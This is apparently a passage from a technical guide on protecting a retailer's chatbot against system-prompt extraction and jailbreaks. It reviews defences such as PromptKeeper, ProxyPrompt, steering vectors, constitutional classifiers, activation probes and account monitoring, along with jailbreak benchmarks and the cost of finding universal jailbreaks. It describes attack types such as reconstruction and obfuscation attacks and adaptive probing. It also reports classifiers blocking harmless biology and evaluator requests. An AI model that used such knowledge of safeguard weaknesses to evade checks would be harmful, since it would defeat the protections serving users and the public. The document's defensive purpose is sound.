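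Yang and colleagues later tested PromptKeeper on prompts modelled on real applications, and it did much worse. A language model rated how much of the prompt leaked and how useful the normal answers were, both from 1 to 10. On the same Llama model, PromptKeeper scored 5.85 for leakage, barely below the 6.14 for a secrecy instruction, and 5.57 for usefulness, compared with 7.64 for the instruction. They explain that answers to open-ended questions vary widely in probability, so PromptKeeper's test wrongly flags many of them as leaks. They were also promoting their own defence, but the explanation fits how PromptKeeper works.

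If PromptKeeper raised these false alarms on 2% of the retailer's harmless answers, 20,000 customers a day would get replies generated without the returns policy. Some of those replies would be wrong, and the errors would be easy to miss because the replies would look normal.

### Substitutes for the prompt's text

ProxyPrompt replaces the prompt with something that is of little use to a thief. A model converts each token of its input into an embedding before doing anything else. Zhuang and colleagues start with random embeddings and adjust them step by step to make this sum as small as possible:

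The formula adds two differences. The first is between the model's answers with the original prompt and its answers with the substitute. The second is between what the model reveals when asked for its instructions and a decoy sentence.

Minimising the first part keeps the chatbot working, and minimising the second makes it reveal the decoy, which the researchers set to "Stop stealing the prompts!" The finished substitute doesn't correspond to any readable text, so much of its content is lost when a model tries to write it out.

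ProxyPrompt protected 94.70% of the 264 pairs, leaving 14 prompts exposed, compared with 151 for the filter. All 14 were for simple classification tasks, and the leaks revealed their general purpose. Without the second part of the sum, about 50 prompts leaked.

In most tests the chatbot kept at least 93% of its normal performance. On a harder task, planning many steps in a simulated house, performance ranged from 35% of normal to slightly above normal, depending on the goal and on how many example questions the researchers used. The main tests used Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Llama-3.1, all from 2024. The attackers could adapt in only one small test, where another model queried a single protected application for ten rounds and failed to recover the prompt.

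Cao and colleagues, who presented their method at the security conference CCS in 2025, keep the prompt out of the model's input altogether. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. Their method adds a fixed list of numbers, the vector *v*, at one layer near the middle:

new values = old values + α × *v*,

where α sets the strength. To find *v*, they collect answers to 800 questions with the prompt and without it, then adjust *v* until the model favours the answers it would have given with the prompt. The model then behaves roughly as instructed, but it has no instructions in its input to repeat.

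On Llama-3-8B, the strongest attack scored 8.43 out of 10 without a defence and 3.56 with the vector. Usefulness was 7.32 with the vector and 7.35 with the written prompt. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the vector again stopped most leaks, but usefulness was only about 4. Cao and colleagues used five applications, and Yang and colleagues used 50 prompts. A sample of questions may not cover everything a complicated prompt is supposed to do.

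An attacker who knew the design could copy most of the prompt's behaviour. Cao and colleagues simulated one who had the same model, unlimited access and a view of the token probabilities. After 5,000 requests, the attacker had a vector that scored 6.89 for usefulness, compared with 7.80 for the real one. The text reconstructed from that vector scored only 3.35. The prompt was still safe by the measures based on wording.

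Both methods make system-prompt changes slower. ProxyPrompt takes five to eight minutes per prompt on the smallest model and about an hour on the largest. The vector takes about 27 minutes, or about 15 after a small edit. The retailer's customer service manager can currently change a written prompt in seconds.

### Which of these the retailer can use

Yang and colleagues' own defence keeps the written prompt and adds a few trained embeddings after the secrecy instruction. They had found that in successful attacks, the model's attention moves from that instruction to the attacker's message as soon as the model starts to answer. The embeddings redirect it to the instruction. The table averages their results over Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are two to three years old and far weaker than the models most chatbots now use.

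| Defence | Leak score (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | 5.5 | 7.2 | Control of the prompt |
| PromptKeeper | 3.7 | 4.7 | The probability of each token |
| Cao and colleagues' vector | 1.4 | 4.2 | The model's parameters |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 1.7 | 6.6 | The model's parameters |

They also tested their method against attackers who knew how it worked. Leaks stayed low until the researchers began choosing the best attempts by comparing them with the actual prompt, which a real attacker cannot do. Similarity to the prompt then reached about 0.67 after 90 rounds, mostly through paraphrases.

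The retailer rents its model, so it can't use ProxyPrompt or either of the last two methods in the table unless its provider offers them. The retailer can use PromptKeeper only if the provider returns enough token probabilities, and Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's service did not.

Checks on incoming messages don't need such access. *Proxy Barrier* has a second model repeat each message word for word and blocks the message if the model does anything else, on the assumption that the message contained an instruction strong enough to divert it. It reports up to 98.8% effectiveness, but the method requires an extra model call for every message.

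*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses whole conversations. It screens each message, links it to the most similar earlier one and examines clusters that look like repeated probing. It caught between 91% and 100% of attacks and added about 33 milliseconds per message. Against two automated attackers that adapted to its responses, at most 1% of attempts recovered an exact copy of the prompt and at most 9% recovered part of it. The design doesn't cover an attacker who spreads the attempts over several accounts.

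The system's false-positive rate reached 3.4%. If 1,000 of the retailer's million daily messages were extraction attempts, the system could also flag about 34,000 ordinary messages, and about 97% of flagged messages would come from genuine customers. The retailer could check answers more closely after a flag but shouldn't block people because of one.

### An order of work for the retailer

Removing secrets from the prompt comes first because it is the only step that still protects them after every other defence has failed. The retailer applies the sorting rule from the previous section to every line. An automatic search can then check for anything that looks like a key whenever somebody edits the prompt.

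The retailer then adds an output filter for the few private lines that remain. It can also put a random code in the prompt, as Serpa and colleagues did, and have the filter look for it. The code would almost never appear in an answer by accident, but a paraphrase of the prompt would leave it out. When the filter finds a match, the service can use the second half of PromptKeeper and write a new answer from a short prompt containing only public information, including the returns policy. This needs no access to the model's internals and adds at most one request, which costs about 0.28 cents.

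Before each release, authorised testers try to extract the system prompt from a private copy of the chatbot, in every language the shop supports. They have to repeat each attempt because answers vary. A weakness that shows in one attempt out of 100 has a 10% chance of appearing in ten tries but a 95% chance in 300. The testers should score the results by meaning as well as wording, and run the same attempts with the system prompt removed to get a baseline. They also need to ask a few thousand ordinary customer questions to see how many good answers the filter blocks. The retailer should repeat the tests when its provider changes the model, even if the prompt stays the same.

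Once the chatbot is public, the retailer logs every match and reviews the conversations around it. It can also search the web for the code and for distinctive phrases from the prompt. If each version of the prompt has its own code, a copy that includes the code shows which version leaked.

Once staff confirm that a leaked text is genuine, they replace anything in it that depended on secrecy. A key left in the prompt by mistake needs replacing within minutes, and a voucher rule needs a new condition in the order system. Rewriting the rest of the prompt achieves little, because whoever extracted the old version can probably extract the new one the same way. The retailer does better to add the successful attempt to its tests and find out why the filter missed it.

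## Building layers of defence against jailbreaks

A jailbreak can harm people who have never used the chatbot, whereas a leaked system prompt mostly harms the operator. Developers of the most capable models therefore no longer rely on the model's own refusals alone. They also add classifiers, watch accounts for patterns of misuse and reserve some abilities for vetted users. Each of these layers also blocks or delays some legitimate users.

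### What a jailbreak can cost

The most serious risk of a jailbreak is that the chatbot gives dangerous help. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The retailer only sells household goods, but if its chatbot runs on a model like that, a stranger who jailbreaks it may get the same knowledge.

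Jailbreaking a chatbot can harm the user who does it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous challenges. A teenager who jailbreaks the model gets past these limits.

Embarrassing the retailer takes much less skill. A customer who gets the support chatbot to insult shoppers can post a screenshot within a minute, and a classifier that looks for weapons advice won't block the insult. Legal responsibility is harder to predict because it depends on the country and on who did what. If someone acts on harmful advice and sues, the retailer will be in a better position with records of its tests and of how it handled earlier warnings.

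### Refusal training and its gaps

The innermost layer is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which can fail on requests unlike its training examples.

OpenAI measured this layer alone by running its models without their production classifiers. It had other AI models write jailbreak prompts to attack GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology and 59.0% of those about cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 97.3% and 91.5%. The test exaggerates Sol's weakness, because the attackers aimed the prompts at earlier models. Familiarity with the attacks probably doesn't fully explain Astra's improvement, since half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

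A refusal rate of 91.5% still gives a persistent attacker good odds. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, and an attacker can learn from each refusal. OpenAI therefore ran a second test in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too.

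A new version of a model can also refuse fewer harmful requests than earlier ones. In October 2026, SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. One test asked for help evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that with the biology classifiers off, the model refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused 100%.

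The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so a test of the complete service would have missed the fault. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

Training a model to refuse more readily can also make it refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI warned that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, may reflect a tendency to refuse requests in general.

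Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) how its members filter such material from training data. The same knowledge often helps with vaccine research or network defence, so thorough filtering makes a model less useful. Even after filtering, a model may work out a dangerous method from harmless facts, or a user may supply the missing information in a message.

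### Separate checks on requests and answers

A classifier outside the model doesn't have to be helpful to the user, so it avoids the conflict between following instructions and refusing. The developer can also retrain it without retraining the main model.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system of this kind. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then used the rules to generate many requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translated some into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained the classifiers on the results and, to reduce false positives, on harmless questions from a contractor.

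One classifier checked each request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. The technical paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the two complemented each other because the input classifier could catch a request designed to get an answer past the output classifier.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical.

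In a test of a revised version of the classifiers, 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, and the true increase could have been close to zero or well above 0.38 points. The attack prompts were fixed in advance, so the test did not measure how well the classifiers would work once people adapted to them.

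Anthropic held a public challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people or teams did so afterwards. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

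Five days is a poor estimate of how long a real service would hold out. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them. But a real attacker can keep trying for months.

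### Reading the request and the answer together

Classifiers that check requests and answers separately can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this weakness. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking material and have the model reassemble them. Obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer, which may then look harmless when read without the request.

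Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A successful jailbreak may therefore produce bad advice. But the large gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request, then checks the answer in the context of that request, a few tokens at a time.

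Paid red-teamers tried to break both designs using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

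The rate at which red-teamers found vulnerabilities fell by about half, but they found only two, so the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about one time in five.

### A cheap screen before the expensive check

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers. To save computing, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of a stronger one. The small one screens everything and passes doubtful exchanges on, so its false positives cost some computing but don't block anybody. This arrangement is called a cascade. If the screen costs *s* per exchange, the stronger check costs *c*, and the screen passes on a fraction *p*, the average cost is

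*s* + *pc*.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the strong one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Together they therefore used 43% (33% + 10%) of the compute needed to run the strong classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from reducing its compute.

A linear probe checks for harmful content using the model's own activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass to one another. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates harmful content. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times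 as many.

A probe that checks an answer while the model is still writing it is hard to train, because a harmful conversation may start innocently. If the training data label every token of such a conversation as harmful, the probe learns to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. Both changes made attacks less successful.

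On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as the stronger classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each using the same data they used to score the combination, which slightly inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well. Anthropic argues in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output.

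In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The formula gives an average cost of about 0.055*c*, down from 0.43*c*, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report. The whole system costs about 40 times less than their original exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from an updated version of the strong classifier, which alone cut costs by a factor of three.

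| System | Computing, relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then strong one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and strong classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

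The final system refused 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month starting December 1, 2025. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% in the 2025 study and reports a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The final system also refused more requests than the two intermediate ones, and its main advantage is that it uses less compute.

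Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence that the system is safer than the previous cascade, because at the cascade's rate they would have found only about two. There is better evidence for checking the request and answer together. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that do this, less than half the rate for separate classifiers, although the tests used different protected models and offered different rewards.

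A universal jailbreak may still exist even though testers found none. Participants in the bounty programme found none in the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. All these tests also concerned weapons of mass destruction, so they are weak evidence of how well similar classifiers would detect fraud or abuse.

OpenAI has adopted a similar approach. The company says that with GPT-5.6 it introduced classifiers that monitor the model's activations in sensitive subject areas and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. It also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in real time.

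### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that the company knowingly blocks. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

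Because of the margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only something that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. At the end of June 2026, it considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

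| Group | Example | Treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some false positives |

A hired security tester and a criminal may send the same request for help breaking into a system. A classifier can't tell from the text which of them has the owner's permission, so Anthropic blocks both until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.

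Most blocked requests go to a weaker model, and the user gets a notice of the switch. The substitute was Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026 and Opus 5 by August. A user who triggers a false positive therefore often gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, and an attacker who jailbreaks the substitute gains less. At launch, Anthropic said this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic blocks some requests without a fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

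The margin was especially hard on biologists. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and acknowledged that this would frustrate legitimate users. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. On August 7, 2026, it announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. People could then ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for their work.

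Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests but did not publish the share it missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection, if any, was lost to achieve the 85% reduction.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or redirected them to Opus 4.8. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were measuring. The safeguards thus made it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's statements about the model.

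Users can also trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A customer of the retailer who asks about a late parcel could trigger a fallback if the order record lists rat poison and pool chemicals.

### What false positives mean for the retailer

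At 1 million requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.38% means 3,800 wrongly refused requests, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. The rebuilt older design, at 0.073%, would wrongly refuse 730. The retailer's real numbers could be much lower, because shoppers rarely ask about anything close to weapons, or higher if the retailer adds classifiers for other subjects.

Even 500 false positives would far outnumber the real attacks. Suppose ten requests in a million are harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them. It then flags 9.5 harmful requests a day and about 500 harmless ones, so only 1.9% of its flags are correct. In general, if *h* is the fraction of requests that are harmful, *d* the fraction of those that the classifier detects and *e* its false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

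*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*e*).

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 0.2% |
| 0.073% | 730 | 1.3% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. If the classifier caught all ten harmful requests, 2.0% of its flags would be correct instead of 1.9%. The retailer needs a much lower false-positive rate or a second, different check. If a second check confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, about nine harmful requests and 25 harmless ones would remain flagged, so about a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes, so the second adds little if both react to the word "poison".

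With these numbers, the retailer can't justify banning people after one flag, because it would ban up to 500 customers a day to remove nine or ten attackers, who could open new accounts. Refusing a single message harms a customer far less, so the retailer can reasonably do that on much weaker evidence.

Requiring two flags before acting against an account helps a great deal if false positives are random. If each customer sends 20 messages a month, the shop has about 1.5 million customers a month. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 15,000 of them would get at least one false flag, but only about 70 would get two or more.

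In practice, false positives cluster in the same accounts. A gardener who asks about weedkiller will probably ask again in similar words and be flagged again. Staff therefore need to read the conversations before they close an account. Spending two minutes on each of the 510 daily flags would take 17 hours a day. Reviewing only accounts with repeated flags takes much less time, but it misses attackers who trigger only one flag per account.

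### Watching accounts and keeping records

An attacker may split a task across conversations that each look harmless. Providers can look for such patterns by monitoring accounts over a longer period. When an account crosses a risk threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI may run further automated checks on it and sometimes has people review it.

Depending on what it finds, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for vetted access, restrict some abilities or close the account. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, so a wrongly flagged user gets a more cautious model before losing the account. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is coarse and may catch people doing useful defensive work. Anthropic is also starting to consider signs of an account's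 trustworthiness, partly to block fewer legitimate requests.

Monitoring of this kind needs stored conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from customers whose contracts had promised that Anthropic would store nothing. According to Forrester, Anthropic does not train on this data, logs any staff access to it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records let Anthropic investigate attacks that it recognises only days later. But organisations with confidential data have to trust Anthropic's controls, and some evaluators withheld their private test questions for this reason.

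If the retailer used a model with this policy, the provider would hold about 30 million shoppers' requests at any time, many with names and order details. The retailer would have to check that its privacy notice and the law allow this. It could also reduce the risk by sending only the details the model needs, such as a delivery date without the address.

The retailer faces the same choice with its own logs. If it stores only the flagged requests for 30 days, it holds about 15,000 at a time instead of 30 million, but it loses the harmless-looking messages that came before them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the whole conversation around each flag for 30 days and delete ordinary conversations sooner, although the retailer will then miss attacks that never triggered a flag.

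### Restricted access for vetted users

Vetting users helps with requests that are legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic offers selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens biology safeguards for verified professionals.

OpenAI has separate programmes for biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it vets organisations and reviews how they plan to use the model. In cybersecurity, individuals can also verify their identity and apply. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would offer the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first and then widen access.

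A vetted account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, so OpenAI requires stronger account security from individuals who use one of its cybersecurity tiers. Vetting also favours people with recognised employers over students and independent researchers, who may have a good reason for a question but no institution to vouch for them. Because a developer may switch off some classifiers for vetted users, the model's own refusals still matter, as SecureBio pointed out when it reported the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra.

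The retailer has no reason to seek such access for its support chatbot. The access would give anonymous shoppers abilities that the developer reserves for people it has checked.

### What an operator renting a model must add

The developer's layers focus on the worst harms. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover automated purchasing tools or scams without a technical element, although Anthropic blocks some of these by other means. No developer's classifier checks replies against the shop's refund rules or standards of politeness. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies building on a model may need their own classifiers and user monitoring.

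Before choosing a provider, the retailer should ask which classifiers cover its API traffic and what its software will receive when one of them blocks a request. The software might receive an error, a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, and the retailer should test how it handles each one.

The retailer's own check can be simpler than the developer's because it only has to judge whether an exchange belongs in a shop's support chat, not recognise every kind of harm. A small model can read the question and answer together and flag anything off-topic, abusive or beyond what the shop has authorised. It would flag a chemistry lesson as off-topic even if it couldn't recognise material about chemical weapons. It might also flag a customer who asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. That customer needs an answer, so in such cases the chatbot can show the manufacturer's safety information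 and offer a member of staff.

A cascade reduces costs by running a simple screen on every exchange and a better check only on those the screen flags. Suppose the better check costs 0.1 cents per exchange and the screen costs 0.01 cents. Running the better check on everything would cost $1,000 a day, more than a third of the $2,810 that the retailer pays for the answers. If the screen flags 5% of exchanges, the two together would cost $150 a day. The retailer can't add a probe to a rented model because the provider doesn't share the model's activations. An operator that runs an open-weight model can add one, but it has to supply all the classifiers and monitoring itself.

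The retailer should also help its provider tell shoppers apart. OpenAI lets companies attach a safety identifier to each user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person. Without identifiers, one attacker could get the chatbot restricted for everyone. The identifier can be a random code that only the retailer can match to a customer.

Finally, people wrongly blocked by these layers need a way to reach the shop. Adding a link to the refusal message so they can contact a person takes little effort, and their complaints will show which harmless questions the classifiers keep misclassifying.

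## Testing and comparing resistance to jailbreaks

A provider's description of its safeguards can be accurate without telling the retailer how hard they are to break. Test results help, but the same model can do well in one test and badly in another because testers differ in what they ask, how long they persist and what they count as a failure.

### Choices that shape the score

Testers have to choose which forbidden requests to use. Some state a harmful purpose openly, while others ask for technical details that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous. Without a jailbreak, models refuse nearly all openly harmful requests. Adam Gleave, who heads the research non-profit FAR.AI, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that with a jailbreak added, models answered these requests almost as readily as technical ones.

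The industry consortium MLCommons runs the same requests with and without publicly known jailbreaks and has the same graders judge both sets of answers. It calls the difference between the two results the resilience gap. MLCommons reported that in an early version of this test, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, and six of those dropped two grades.

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and gives every model the same test, but developers can learn to block those attacks. An adaptive attacker changes its approach after each refusal, as a real attacker would. Cisco (2026), which sells protection for AI systems, argues that widely used benchmarks understate the risk from persistent attackers because they allow only one message per attempt.

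Testers also have to judge whether each answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Researchers often used to count any answer that opened with an agreement to help. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that this no longer works, because OpenAI trains its models to reply helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part. Such an answer may begin with "Sure" and contain only safety advice.

Finally, a test needs harmless requests as well, or a model that refuses everything will get a perfect score.

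### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four companies' models in June and July 2026. The tests, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), used 360 forbidden requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests are openly harmful. The other half are technical, and outside experts reviewed them to check that they had little legitimate use.

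The team broke mostly public jailbreaks into 67 components and combined these into 1,500 fixed attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

Testing every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The team instead tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack succeeded at least half the time, they retested it on 24 more. They ran only the attacks that remained after this second round on all 72.

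| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the red-teamer's 500 | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random attacks.

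The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. The red-teamer had ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have had an advantage because they had dealt with FAR.AI's methods before the leaderboard existed. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported that it had found critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with both companies to reduce them. This earlier work is also a reason to trust the result, since it suggests that this kind of testing leads to better safeguards.

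### How grading errors affect the count

Three automated graders judged each answer. One checked whether it gave real help, another checked whether it addressed the request, and the third measured how much of a prepared list of harmful information it contained. An attack counted as a success only if all three scores reached their thresholds. Compared with human labels for 600 answers, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

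Because of these misses, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. If an attack really succeeds on a fraction *p* of requests, graders with these error rates will report an average of

0.764*p* + 0.023(1 − *p*).

This reaches 0.75 only when *p* is about 0.98. In biology, the graders missed 33% of successes and never counted a failure as a success, so an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average.

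The errors can't be spread evenly, because ten biology attacks passed the threshold on Grok 4.3. Even so, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of good defences than it appears. Gleave explains the absence differently, saying that developers began with biology and have had longer to improve those safeguards.

### What the cost figures mean

FAR.AI appears to have calculated the headline costs by dividing its spending on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. If so, it spent about $3,650 on Grok (63 × $58) and $5,000 on Gemini (18 × $278). Gemini's cost per universal jailbreak is 4.8 times Grok's, partly because the attacks found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok and partly because testing Gemini cost more in total. A model can therefore look more secure partly because its provider charges more.

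Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and stops after finding it:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried × attempts per attack.

The result is raised when many of the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find. Confirming that an attack is reliable takes about 103 attempts. An attacker who first screens each attack with eight attempts, and confirms only the 5% that pass, needs an average of about 13 attempts per attack.

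With screening, the estimates for Grok range from $102 to $206 per domain, excluding biology. Without screening, they range from $719 to $954. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the team used. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, compared with $206 by this method. The lower number is probably another simple average.

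The team calculated the $14,200 figure by applying a rule for experiments with no successes and converting the resulting limit into dollars. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, for example, the true share of working attacks is probably below 3 in 1,000, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of finding none (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Every combination of model and domain without a universal jailbreak has the same $14,200 figure, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break. It also applies only to someone who searches FAR.AI's collection at random. Gleave estimated that a determined expert could break either company's safeguards in weeks, which might cost more in wages than in computing.

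### The Minimal Standard and the developers' replies

FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the leaderboard. The standard requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with the five kinds of threat. It covers only fixed attacks, not those that adapt to the model's replies.

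A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but one that fails can be broken by attacks that other companies already block with publicly described defences. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems. The retailer could set the same condition for its provider, as long as it also runs its own checks on any model that passes.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic credited its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company that now develops Grok, did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

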